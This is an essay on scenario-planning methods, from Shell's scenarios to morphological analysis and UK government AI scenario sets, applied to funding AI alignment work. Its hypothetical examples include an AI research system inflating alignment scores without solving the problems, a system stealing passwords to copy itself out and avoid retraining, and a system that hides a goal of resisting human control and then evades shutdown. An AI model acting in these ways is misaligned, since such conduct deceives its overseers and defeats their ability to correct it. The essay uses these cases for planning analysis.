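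A phantom scenario would also help here. The foundation could suppose that research speeds up five years later than it expects, then work out how much it would regret funding verification early.

### Where grids go wrong

**Some axes are outcomes.** *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* (Ramirez, Lang and colleagues) describes how Fazer, a Finnish food company, started with questions such as what it would do if margins fell drastically. Its planners found these questions too focused on the company, so they turned to the assumptions about the outside world behind its strategy. They wrote a scenario in which climate change badly damages the crops Fazer buys and countermeasures fall short. A fall in margins could have many causes, each needing a different response, whereas with a crop failure planners can focus on particular suppliers and growing regions.

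Whether an axis is a driver or an outcome depends on who is planning. In 2025, Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, built its scenarios around two uncertainties: whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. Unum can reasonably use job displacement as a driver because it results from decisions by employers, developers and governments, and Unum can do little about it. A labour ministry could not reasonably do the same, because reducing displacement would be part of its plan.

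**Axes can move together.** Unum's two uncertainties are an example, because widespread job losses would push a government to intervene. If two axes always moved together, two of the four cells would be empty and the grid would in effect have one axis.

The axes of the alignment grid are also linked, though more loosely. Developers who find alignment hard may trust AI with less of their research, which would slow that research. All four cells are possible, but as with rivalry and a treaty, the link affects their probabilities, so the foundation should not assign each cell a 25% probability by default. If the link is so strong that one cell has almost no probability, the team should replace one of the axes with a driver earlier in the causal chain.

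Wack might have been less troubled by linked variables. Futurescreening (2015), summarising research by Chermack and Coons on his papers, reports his view that in the real world a single variable never moves alone. Changing several variables together helps make a story believable, but it also makes the scenario set harder to learn from, because a reader cannot tell which change made a plan succeed.

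**A third driver can enter the stories unnoticed.** UNDP advises teams to bring other drivers into each story after choosing the two axes. Suppose the writer of the fast and hard cell reasons that obvious danger would bring governments together, and so includes a treaty. The writer of the fast and easy cell sees no such danger and describes a race. Verification will then look like an excellent investment in the first story, but partly because its writer assumed that rivals would cooperate. The foundation could easily conclude that hard alignment alone makes verification worthwhile.

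A team can catch this by listing the value of every important driver in each finished story. If rivals' behaviour varies, the team can hold it constant across the four cells. But that hides its effect, so when the decision depends on rivals' behaviour, as it does here, the team should write the fast and hard story twice, once with cooperative rivals and once with uncooperative ones.

A grid with two ends per axis leaves out the dangerous case in between, where short-term fixes work until systems become highly capable. Convergence Analysis notes that axes can have more than two values. It combines Anthropic's three cases for alignment difficulty with three timelines from the economist Anton Korinek: business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about five. A small research team can work through the resulting nine scenarios one by one, but nine is probably too many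 for a board meeting.

### Reasoning backwards from disaster and from success

These repairs improve the cells, but every story still starts from the two chosen axes. Derbyshire and Wright, quoted in Roth et al. (2024), complain that planners now treat scenario building as a rather simple off-the-shelf tool, and they want a wider analysis of causes. For the fast and hard cell, a team could ask what triggers the acceleration, but also what resources it depends on, such as chips and data, which rules and institutions shape it, and what the people involved are trying to achieve. Two stories with the same trigger may turn out differently. For instance, an agreement could slow developers who race because they fear one another, but probably not developers who race because each expects to win.

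Wright and Goodwin worry more about the extreme events that a grid leaves out. Johansen quotes their warning that the way a team builds its scenarios is likely to limit the range of those scenarios. They propose assuming that a rare event with large effects has already happened, then working backwards to the conditions that made it possible.

In one scenario, a laboratory discovers in 2029 that two years of its alignment results are worthless because the AI system that did the research had learned to raise the scores without solving the problems. This could happen only if the laboratory had delegated most of the work, its staff had checked the scores more than the methods, and nobody had independently repeated the experiments. A laboratory can look for each of these conditions today.

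The story also shows a gap in the alignment grid. Until the discovery, everyone at the laboratory would have placed themselves in one of the cells where alignment is easy. The grid varies how hard alignment is but not how hard it appears to be, and the foundation will act on how hard it appears. The foundation could add "misleading test results" as a driver, or at least write one story in which the signposts point to the wrong column.

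Backward reasoning has its own weakness because many routes can lead to the same event. A team that finds one convincing route may stop looking and prepare only for that one. The method also starts from an outcome, so the team has to keep working backward until it reaches drivers. Johansen, who distrusts causal chains in general, thinks even the improved method restricts planners unnecessarily.

The same reasoning can start from a good outcome. A "theory of victory" describes how people might avoid an existential catastrophe and the steps needed to do so. Convergence Analysis argues that such theories may be more useful than descriptions of threats, because it is easier to design a strategy that achieves one thing than one that avoids many. Researchers have done much less work on theories of victory than on threats. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe six ways the transition to transformative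 AI could go well, and Räuker and Aird offer five categories that largely overlap with these.

Convergence Analysis proposes that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. Sustainability matters because small annual risks accumulate. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the total stays below 10% over any length of time. A pause that keeps the annual risk low but constant therefore only gives people time, which they must use to find a lasting solution. Convergence Analysis accepts that such a pause may still be the best available plan in the short term.

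A planner with a theory of victory can easily treat every step as something the plan will achieve. For Shell's B family of scenarios, Wack's team also started from the outcome its audience wanted and worked back to its requirements, and found that they depended on geology, other governments and luck. Someone whose theory of victory is a verified pause should likewise separate the steps that money can buy, such as inspection technology, from those that depend on others, such as whether China and the United States would both accept inspectors. The second group belongs in the columns of the decision table. Convergence Analysis similarly says that some theories guide action across many scenarios, while others work only in particular ones, such as those where technical safety is easy.

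### AI in Shell's own scenarios

Shell now develops scenarios by reasoning both forward from the present and backward from a chosen outcome. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) reworked two of the company's earlier scenarios for a world that uses AI and added a third.

The new scenario, Surge, begins with AI. People welcome it, productivity rises, and the growing economy and its data centres need more energy. In *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, a slide presentation for Shell, Wood (2025) says that governments compromise on data and hardware security because the economic benefits meet more immediate needs. Shell calculates the effect on GDP by multiplying output per worker by the number of workers. AI raises output per worker but displaces some workers, so its overall effect depends on which change is larger. Shell (2025) also expects AI to change how companies build energy equipment,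 with more of it made on assembly lines in standard units, including small nuclear reactors and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

In Archipelagos, countries put their own security first, and disputes over trade, borders and resources hold technology back. Horizon starts from a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and warming of no more than 1.5°C by the end of the century, and asks what the world would have to do to reach it. Shell calls the first two scenarios "exploratory", because it does not assume their outcomes, and Horizon "normative". It says Horizon is based on what is technically possible, but not necessarily plausible.

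Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps all three scenarios and makes Archipelagos bleaker. The figures below come from Shell (2026), a blog post on the new edition, which came out on 15 January.

| Scenario | Where it starts | World economy | Net-zero CO₂ | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | AI raises productivity | Highest growth | 2080 | 2°C |
| Archipelagos | Global influence shifts and countries turn inward | About 8% smaller than Horizon's in 2050 | 2100–2150 | About 2.5°C |
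| Horizon | The climate target | Growth of 2.5–3% until 2030, then just under 2% | 2050 | Below 1.5°C |

Surge and Archipelagos therefore start from different drivers, and their climate figures follow from those drivers, while Horizon starts from a required climate result. This difference is acceptable as long as readers know about it. An investor can test a plan for a gas terminal against Surge and Archipelagos as two possible futures. Horizon is more useful for asking which policies the target would need, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is as likely as the others.

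The two exploratory scenarios have a different problem, which is that they confound geopolitics with technology. Surge has rapid AI adoption and strong growth, while Archipelagos has trade disputes and slower technology. Wood (2026), in *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios*, observes that geopolitics and technology can both influence growth, but a reader comparing the two scenarios cannot tell how much of the difference comes from each. The set also has no scenario in which AI advances rapidly in a divided world. This omission is strange because China and the United States compete for dominance in AI in Surge. An energy company may not need such a scenario if the others already cover the range of demand it has to plan for. But rivals in a hurry have the least time to test their systems, so this combination is one of the most important for alignment.

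Comparing the two editions of Archipelagos shows the effect of a divided world slightly more clearly than comparing Archipelagos with Surge, where the role of AI also changes. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, Shell mainly made the geopolitics worse, and projected warming rose from 2.2°C to 2.5°C. Shell also updated its historical data and reduced support for new low-carbon technologies in the story, so geopolitics may not account directly for the whole 0.3°C.

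## Building scenarios from many variables: morphological analysis

Shell's 2026 set has no scenario in which AI advances quickly in a divided world. A team that starts by writing stories can leave out such a combination without noticing. Morphological analysis makes omissions visible because the analyst first lists every combination of the variables' values and then needs a reason to remove any of them. The method can handle ten or more variables, but the quality of the result depends heavily on the reasons for removing combinations.

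### Zwicky's five steps

Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, quotes the procedure from Zwicky's main book on the subject. In outline, the analyst should:

1. State the problem as exactly as possible.
2. Find all the variables that might matter to the solution, and list the values each can take.
3. Build a "morphological box", a table that contains every combination of values.
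4. Examine every combination in the light of what the solution has to achieve.
5. Choose the best ones and put them into practice, which usually takes a further study of the same kind.

Ritchey illustrates this with a simplified version of Zwicky's search for new engines. Energy starts in one form, passes through a second and is stored in a third. Each stage can use any of five forms (kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal or nuclear), which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. Kinetic–electrical–chemical describes a hydroelectric plant charging a battery, and chemical–thermal–kinetic describes an engine driving a flywheel. Working through the full list forces engineers to consider conversions they would otherwise miss.

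An engineer can finish by building the best combination. Scenario planners can't choose the future, so they have to keep the undesirable combinations too. This makes the fourth step, deciding which combinations are possible, the hard part for them.

### Checking pairs instead of whole combinations

The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of values. If there are k variables, with n₁, n₂, … nₖ values:

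configurations = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

This multiplication produced the Centre for Future Generations' 512 combinations and a British government team's 32. Larger tables quickly become unmanageable. A Swedish study of the country's bomb shelters, for example, had ten variables and more than 100,000 configurations.

In the 1980s Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland independently developed a shortcut, which Ritchey calls cross-consistency assessment. The analyst judges pairs of values instead of whole configurations. If two values cannot occur together, every configuration that contains both is impossible. To count the pairs, multiply the numbers of values for each pair of variables and add up the results:

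pairs = Σ nᵢ × nⱼ, for every pair of variables i < j

The table shows both numbers for variables with four values each.

| Variables | Configurations | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 96 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 240 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 448 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 720 |

The number of pairs grows more slowly than the number of configurations because a new variable multiplies the configurations but only adds to the pairs. A seventh variable with four values would quadruple the 4,096 configurations, but the analyst would only have to compare those four values with the 24 already in the table, which adds 96 pairs. Ruling out a pair also eliminates every configuration that contains it, which with six variables is 4⁴ = 256 configurations.

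*Strategic Decision Support using Computerised Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2004) distinguishes logical contradictions, which follow from the meanings of the words, from empirical ones, which are combinations that experience makes very implausible. Analysts can also exclude combinations as unacceptable, but Ritchey advises great care with this. For example, a planner who removed every future in which developers ignore safety rules would never test a plan against that possibility.

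The check often leaves too many futures to read one by one. For Sweden's nuclear inspectorate, Ritchey's team reduced over a million possible threats to 2,154. Users then searched these by fixing the values of some variables. For instance, a lone insider who wants to stop a plant from operating appears in 24 of them.

Checking pairs also misses contradictions that involve three or more values. Suppose a laboratory finishes each AI model before starting the next. It could release a model every three months with either two months of training or two months of testing, and it could combine two months of each if it released models less often. All three pairs are possible, but the three values together require four months of work every three months. Pairwise checks would not remove this combination, so someone still has to read the surviving configurations.

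### Threats to Norway

Johansen and a small group of experts used the method in 2006 to prepare scenarios for a review of Norway's armed forces. They asked what external threats the country might face and split the question into four variables.

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Actor | State; network; business enterprise; individuals |
| Goal | Regime change; political concessions; military exercises or intelligence gathering; economic gain |
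| Method | Control of the entire territory; control of part of it; denial of access; symbolic use of force; peacetime operations; attack on infrastructure or the population; economic force; crime |
| Means | Large-scale military force; limited military force; large-scale non-military force; limited non-military force; economic sanctions; other |

These values give 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 configurations. The number of pairs is (4 × 4) + (4 × 8) + (4 × 6) + (4 × 8) + (4 × 6) + (8 × 6) = 176. After the group judged all the pairs, 12 configurations remained.

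The group then used judgement rather than a formula to merge similar configurations into six classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations. For example, it combined three of the twelve configurations as "terrorist attack" because in each one a network or an individual attacks infrastructure or the population for political ends.

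Planners use each class to identify what the armed forces must be able to do. In a strategic attack, for instance, the forces must defend territory, protect vital infrastructure and receive allied reinforcements. More detailed scenarios within the class specify where the enemy advances and how fast, so that planners can work out how many ships or soldiers each task needs.

The gravest threat, a state occupying all of Norway to overthrow the government, is missing from the twelve. The group excluded it by marking the pair "state" and "control of the entire territory" as inconsistent. States have often conquered whole countries, so this was a judgement about Russia, the only candidate the group could identify. Russia would have needed a long build-up of forces, which would have given NATO time to organise a defence. The exclusion also removed regime change from the set, because the group believed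 it required control of the whole country.

Going by the paper's table of judgements, reversing this judgement would restore only one configuration, the worst one. The exclusion may have been right, since a small country can't buy forces for every threat, but it treats a forecast about one country's strength as an impossibility. Johansen notes that changing any judgement would change the result and recommends testing alternatives.

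An AI planner might similarly rule out a future in which one developer dominates, because the leading companies are only a few months apart. That judgement could become wrong within a year, so it needs a signpost, such as the gap between the best and second-best models.

### What the 2022 revision changed

The first set of classes fitted some later events but not others. Russia's attack on Georgia in 2008 fitted "strategic attack", and Anders Behring Breivik's bombing and shootings in 2011 fitted "terrorist attack". Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 did not fit any class well. At first it was unclear who the soldiers were, what they wanted and whether a military attack was taking place. The set also had no class for Russian interference in foreign elections.

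Johansen (2022) therefore rebuilt the table in *Scenarioklasser for forsvarsplanlegging*. The new table has the same four variables but different values: two actors, three goals, nine methods and six means. The new methods include cyber operations and attempts to influence public opinion, and "irregular forces" are now among the means. The table gives 324 configurations and 135 pairs of values. Of the configurations, 32 remain, and they form nine classes.

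| Class | Configurations in the first set | Configurations in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | 2 |
| Limited attack | 3 | 8 |
| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | 3 |
| Terrorist attack | 3 | 2 |
| Criminality | 2 | – |
| Peacetime military operations | 1 | – |
| Unconventional warfare | – | 7 |
| Military positioning | – | 3 |
| Influence operations | – | 4 |
| Economic use of force | – | 1 |
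| Economic positioning | – | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **32** |

An earlier revision, in 2018, tried to cover events like those in Crimea with a class called "subversion". Johansen dropped the class because the word describes an intention, to undermine a government, and doesn't specify what the attacker does.

The revision keeps the judgement that no state could take all of Norway, but now explicitly bases it on the assumption that NATO remains stronger than Russia in conventional forces. Yet it also lists uncertainty about NATO among the main challenges for planners, including the possibility that the alliance survives only in name. It says a full invasion would then become relevant, but leaves this future out because it would require Norway to rethink its entire defence policy, which is a strange reason when the scenarios are meant to test that policy.

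Five weeks after the date on the revision, Russia invaded Ukraine and sent troops towards Kyiv. This suggests that a state may attempt regime change without the strength to achieve it, so an attacker's lack of capacity is weak evidence that an attack is impossible. However, the invasion doesn't refute a judgement about attacking a NATO member.

### Johansen's case against causal chains

Johansen prefers fixed types of threat because he distrusts the causal reasoning in Shell's method. In human societies, effects are not proportional to their causes, so planners will often get a causal chain wrong, which biases the whole set of scenarios. Even those who get it right will tend to leave out wars that nobody can explain in advance.

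He supports this with research by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, who argue that wars between states follow a power law. Small wars are common and very large ones are rare, but no size is typical, because feedback between the two sides can turn a minor clash into a major war. A planner who reasons forward from the clash will probably expect a minor war.

He thinks the usual advice to write no more than four scenarios makes things worse, because it draws planners towards visible trends and likely developments. This is most harmful in defence planning, since the wars planners prepare for are rare and extreme.

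Johansen's answer is to classify threats without explaining how they arise. Each class is a fixed point in the table, and the analyst claims only that such a threat could exist. Together the classes should cover every threat without overlapping. The table includes unlikely classes as well as likely ones, and outsiders can trace each exclusion to a particular judgement. Johansen accepts that nobody can be certain the table covers everything.

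The argument is a strong reason not to limit a scenario set to futures with a convincing history, but a weaker reason to leave out causes. If feedback makes wars grow, feedback is itself a cause, and governments can try to weaken it, for instance by keeping a direct line open between commanders.

Johansen's table also contains causes. A goal is a motive, so each configuration is a short causal story, such as a state seizing part of the country because it wants political concessions. No value in the table covers an attack that nobody intended, although accidents and misperceptions were among his main reasons for avoiding causal chains. In the revision, "coercive diplomacy" and "military positioning" involve the same actor, methods and means. They differ only in whether the state wants to change Norwegian policy or to gain something else, which an observer could not tell from watching its warships.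 Johansen dropped "subversion" because the term named an intention, but he still needs intentions to separate these two.

The judgements about pairs depend even more on beliefs about causes. The group ruled out an occupation because it expected a Russian build-up to bring NATO reinforcements. The revision rules out large-scale military force as a means of attacking civilian targets because the force would be out of proportion to the method, which assumes that attackers keep the two in proportion. Ritchey writes that cross-consistency assessment makes no reference to causality, but his example from the bomb-shelter study does. He considers exposing all citizens to the same risk inconsistent with giving no region priority, because an enemy would concentrate on the big cities.

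Johansen has therefore moved the causal assumptions out of the scenarios and into the table of judgements. They are harder to challenge there, since the table shows which pairs the group excluded but not why. In both of his accounts, he explains only some of the judgements, because explaining all of them would take too much space.

### What a fixed type cannot show an alignment planner

Suppose a laboratory makes a similar table for AI. In one configuration, an AI system uses stolen passwords to copy itself to outside servers to avoid retraining. The security team can practise responding to the copying, whatever led the system to do it.

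The people who decide how to train the system also need to know why it avoids retraining. It may have learned to do so because its training rewarded finishing tasks by any means, or because someone tampered with the training data. The first problem calls for a different training method and the second for better security. Both causes lead to the same configuration, so the table can't show which investment would help.

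It also can't show how much warning the laboratory would have. The system might try smaller evasions for months beforehand, or it might behave perfectly until the day it escaped. A developer deciding how long to test each model needs to know which is more likely. Johansen acknowledges this limit in the revision. He describes the classes as snapshots without a past or future, and notes that a real conflict can begin in one class and end in another.

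The largest gap is that a set of fixed types can show how well a plan copes with each event, but not how much the plan reduces the chance of that event. Prevention matters because armed forces are partly meant to deter attacks, and most of the value of alignment research comes from preventing disasters.

These problems come from Johansen's choice of variables, and the method works with any variables. A laboratory could use alignment difficulty, the speed of AI research and the behaviour of rivals. For testing strategies, Ritchey recommends building two linked tables, one for factors the planner can't directly control and one for those it can, which matches the distinction between drivers and levers. In one Swedish example, the first table describes the response to a release of nerve gas in a department store and the second describes the rescue services' resources. Users could see how better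 planning and training would improve the response, and the model is useful for decisions because it includes this causal claim.

Johansen's revision follows a similar rule. It keeps Norway's own choices out of the scenarios and considers them in the later analysis.

### Fifteen million AI futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied morphological analysis to AI on a far larger scale. They used 14 variables, including how suddenly advanced AI arrives, who develops it, how countries compete and how well existing safety techniques work. Four variables have four values and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations. The paper reports a total of 47 values, but these counts add up to 46.

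The team surveyed people at AI companies, universities and defence organisations, as well as users of online AI alignment forums. Respondents rated each value separately. There were 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact. Ratings varied most among respondents who reported only a basic knowledge of the subject.

The team then averaged the ratings for each pair of values. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. The k-means algorithm sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores. The user of k-means sets the number of groups, so the team itself chose to have four scenarios. It assigned each value to the group where that value scored highest and wrote a scenario for each group.

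| Scenario | How AI develops | When advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, as countries turn inward | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Faster than institutions can manage, under powerful companies | 2042–2062 | Gradual damage to society |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | As a network of interacting systems | 2042–2062 | Misaligned goals |
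| Emergence | In a sudden jump during an arms race | Before 2042 | System failures and power-seeking AI |

The dates reflect opinion in 2022 and are much later than leading developers now expect. The method has more lasting problems.

The consistency check seems to have removed almost nothing. The team clustered 1,120 pairs, while the formula gives 981 for the 14 variables, or 1,119 if the survey's three additional superintelligence scenarios count as a fifteenth variable. In Norway, the same check eliminated more than 98% of the configurations.

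The average of two likelihoods is also a poor measure of whether both things will happen. The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one, but an average is never lower than the smaller number. A sudden transition scored 0.45 and AI that barely improves scored 0.27, so the pair scores 0.36, even though the paper's definitions rule out the two happening together. The ratings also aren't probabilities, since the scores for the three possible arrival periods (0.42, 0.66 and 0.43) add up to 1.51.

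Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between the variables and treated high ones as signs that the variables influence each other. For example, the ratings for race dynamics and for the type of developer correlated at 0.993. But these are correlations between people's answers. If some people give higher ratings than others throughout, their answers will correlate even if the things rated have no effect on one another.

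More seriously, clustering by score groups high-impact values together, so "Emergence" combines a sudden transition, an arms race, power-seeking AI and the shortest timeline. None of the four scenarios has advanced AI arriving early while countries cooperate, so a government could not use them to learn whether cooperation would help on a short timeline.

One of the 14 variables, the "dominant risk class" (misuse, failures or structural risks), is an outcome. Another is the technical safety problem that proves most dangerous. A developer who tested a safety plan against "Emergence" would be assuming from the start that the AI seeks power, when the purpose of the plan may be to prevent this. The table also includes governance and safety standards, which the paper describes as areas that policy can directly change. Ritchey's two tables would have separated these policy levers from the drivers,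 and the outcomes could have come at the end of each story.

The study is more useful as a source of variables. Its appendix defines every value, so another team could take the drivers from the list, judge which pairs of values are consistent, and choose its own scenarios.

### Scoring how values influence one another

A consistency check treats each pair of values as possible or impossible, so it can't show that a pair is possible but unlikely to last. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, adds this information. As Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts score how strongly each value promotes or hinders every value of the other variables, then use the scores to look for stable futures. The scores can come from experts or published research. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute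 that developed the method, lists energy, climate and sustainability as typical uses.

To test a configuration, the analyst adds up, for each variable, the scores that each of its possible values receives from the rest of the configuration. The configuration is self-consistent if every value in it has the highest total for its variable or ties for the highest.

Suppose a foundation is interested in three variables: relations between the United States and China (rivalry or cooperation), a treaty limiting AI development (signed or not), and the speed of AI research (fast or slow). The scores below are invented. A positive score favours the value at the top of the column and a negative score favours its opposite.

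| Influence of | on rivalry | on a treaty | on fast research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | | −2 | +1 |
| Cooperation | | +2 | 0 |
| Treaty | −1 | | −3 |
| No treaty | 0 | | +1 |
| Fast research | +2 | +1 | |
| Slow research | −1 | −1 | |

Fast research makes rivalry worse, for example, but it also alarms governments and so makes a treaty slightly more attractive.

There are eight configurations. An ordinary consistency check would keep them all, because every pair is possible. Cross-impact balance analysis keeps only two.

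- **Rivalry, no treaty, fast research.** The total for rivalry is +2 + 0 = +2. The total for a treaty is −2 + 1 = −1, which favours no treaty. The total for fast research is +1 + 1 = +2. All three values match the configuration.
- **Cooperation, treaty, slow research.** The totals are −2 for rivalry, +1 for a treaty and −3 for fast research, so these values also support one another.

The other six configurations each contain at least one value that the other values work against. For example, when rivalry is combined with a treaty and slow research, the total for rivalry is −2, so relations would tend to improve.

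The foundation can also use the scores to examine a lever. Suppose reliable inspections would stop rivalry from being an obstacle to a treaty, raising that score from −2 to 0. The total for a treaty in the race would become +1, and the race would no longer be self-consistent. If inspections raised the score only to −1, the two values would tie and the race would remain self-consistent. If the foundation believes the scores, it learns from this comparison how good the inspections need to be.

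After the race breaks down, the new treaty slows research, which reduces the alarm that led governments to sign it. If relations improve before governments abandon the treaty, the world settles into cooperation. If governments abandon it first, research can speed up and the race can resume. The scores show both pressures but not which acts faster.

The method handles loops like this one, which a standard Bayesian network can't. But the analyst has to score each pair in both directions, which takes twice as many judgements as a consistency check: 24 for this small example and 1,962 for the 14 variables in the study by Kilian and colleagues. Adding the scores also assumes that each influence works the same way whatever else is happening.

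The method favors stable futures, which is a drawback for alignment. A world in which rivals have just signed a treaty and research is still fast may last only a few months, but someone could train a dangerous system in that time. The foundation should keep such a configuration if its plan has to work during the transition. The two stable futures also differ in all three variables, so comparing them can't show how much the treaty alone achieves.

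Alignment difficulty fits into the method easily. None of the other variables affects it, so "easy" and "hard" tie at zero and the method keeps both. It can still affect the other variables. If hard alignment added 2 to the score for a treaty, the race would be self-consistent only when alignment was easy. That score would apply only if governments knew that alignment was hard.

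## Choosing a few scenarios that keep the drivers apart

The two stable futures in the treaty example differ in all three variables, so nobody can tell the variables' effects apart. This problem, called confounding, arises when drivers change together across a scenario set. Adding scenarios helps only if the planner picks ones that separate the drivers' effects. Experimenters face the same problem when they can run only a few trials, and their solution also works for scenarios.

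### Three drivers in four scenarios

Suppose the foundation cares about three yes-or-no drivers: whether AI research is fast, whether alignment is hard, and whether a joint pause is possible, meaning that rivals would agree to one and keep to it. Each of the eight combinations has a three-digit code, with one digit per driver in the order above, 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, 110 means fast research, hard alignment and no possible pause.

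Many teams would write a set that runs from the best case to the worst. Here that might be 001, 101, 111 and 110, with one thing going wrong at each step. The stories would be easy to follow, but a pause would be impossible only in the worst case. Hard alignment would appear only alongside fast research, so the set couldn't show whether slower research would help when alignment is hard.

The following four scenarios do better.

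| Code | AI research | Alignment | Joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Slow | Easy | Impossible |
| 011 | Slow | Hard | Possible |
| 101 | Fast | Easy | Possible |
| 110 | Fast | Hard | Impossible |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, once each. Alignment is hard in one of the two fast scenarios and easy in the other, and the same is true of the two slow ones. So if a plan does worse on average when research is fast, the foundation can't blame alignment difficulty alone. Statisticians call this a fractional factorial design, because it uses a fraction of the possible combinations.

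The four scenarios, half of the eight possible combinations, can separate the drivers' effects only if those effects are additive. Suppose that, however hard alignment is, a six-year research project finishes in time unless research is fast and no pause is possible. The project then finishes in time in 000, 011 and 101 but not in 110. That is both of the scenarios with easy alignment but only one of the two with hard alignment. Hard alignment therefore appears to delay the project, although the delay comes from the combination of the other two drivers.

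The foundation can check a suspicion like this by adding a fifth scenario, 100, which differs from 110 only in that alignment is easy. The project fails there too, so alignment difficulty is not the cause of the failure.

The four scenarios also leave out 111, in which research is fast, alignment is hard and rivals would accept a pause. A foundation considering paying for verification needs this scenario in its set, because its money might do the most good there. The other four combinations (001, 010, 100 and 111) are just as well balanced and include 111, but they leave out 110. If both 110 and 111 matter to the decision, the foundation should write five scenarios.

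Four scenarios can't show every pair of values for more than three yes-or-no drivers. Six are enough for up to ten drivers, although some pairs then appear more often than others. The planner should first check that the chosen combinations are consistent, since planners learn nothing from an impossible future. The scenarios in a balanced set need not be equally likely. The foundation may think 110 is much more likely than 000 and still learn from comparing them.

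### The British government's first set

The British government has published numerical scores for two sets of AI scenarios, so anyone can check them for confounding. Its science advisers drew up the first set hurriedly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains that the team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. They gave each heading two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and eliminated the implausible combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five scenarios they considered diverse and interesting enough.

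Scenarios can seem very different and still confound their drivers. The team scored each scenario from 1 to 5 under each heading. The two scenarios with open access to AI scored 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with restricted access scored 4, 4 and 5. The correlation between access and safety is −0.94. (Correlation ranges from −1, when one score falls in step as the other rises, to +1, when they rise together.) An official deciding whether to restrict open models would have found no scenario in which AI was open and safe, or restricted and unsafe, so restriction would have looked like a way to achieve safety whether or not it is one.

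### The 2026 set

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced that set in June 2026. The team kept the method and most of the headings but, in response to reviewers, separated job losses from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. This gave six uncertainties. Higher scores mean more capable AI, more widely distributed development and access, more secure systems, more adoption, more job losses and more cooperation.

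| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and companies use AI cautiously. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best, and criminals exploit them. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms and most people keep their jobs. In Transformation Economy, AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, but it replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI speeds up its own development during an arms race between the United States and China.

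Six uncertainties make 15 pairs, and these four have the strongest correlations.

| Pair | Correlation | A future the set lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and labour displacement | +0.76 | AI outperforms experts but mainly helps workers |
| Cooperation and labour displacement | −0.76 | Countries cooperate despite heavy job losses |
| Adoption and labour displacement | +0.73 | AI replaces many workers although few firms rely on it |
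| Security and cooperation | +0.69 | Countries cooperate but AI remains unsafe |

An annex implies that Slow Burn should score 2 for distribution, but that change would not affect any of these four figures.

The new set confounds its drivers less than the old one, at least by this measure. Access and security, whose correlation was the worst fault of the 2023 set, now have a correlation of only −0.18. The new heading for displacement (job losses) was also worth adding. Adoption scores 4 in both Augmented Growth and Take-Off, but displacement scores 2 in one and 5 in the other, and a single heading for both drivers would have hidden that difference.

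A scenario set can lack an important combination of drivers even when their correlation is modest. The correlation between capability and security is only −0.33, because security varies a good deal among the less capable scenarios. But the only scenario with capability above 3 also has the worst security, so no scenario combines high capability with better security.

### What Take-Off hides from an alignment planner

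During training, the leading AI system in Take-Off acquires a goal of resisting human control, which it hides from its operators. They dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race, and by 2030 the system controls critical infrastructure.

Open Frontier also involves some loss of control. Weaker AI systems occasionally go rogue, gather resources, evade shutdown and run huge numbers of copies of themselves, but most of the harm in that scenario comes from people misusing open models. A misaligned leading system appears only in Take-Off, which also has the fastest progress, the heaviest job losses and the joint lowest cooperation.

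Suppose an official has to choose between working toward an international slowdown and paying for better alignment methods. Either could plausibly have prevented the disaster in Take-Off. A slowdown would have removed the pressure to ignore warnings, and better methods might have prevented or exposed the hidden goal. To find out which would help more, the official has to compare Take-Off with futures that each differ from it in only one respect.

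The set has no such future. Augmented Growth differs from Take-Off in every score except adoption. Transformation Economy shares Take-Off's low cooperation, but its AI is less capable and more secure. In the three-digit code used earlier, Take-Off is roughly 110 and Augmented Growth roughly 001, so they differ in every digit.

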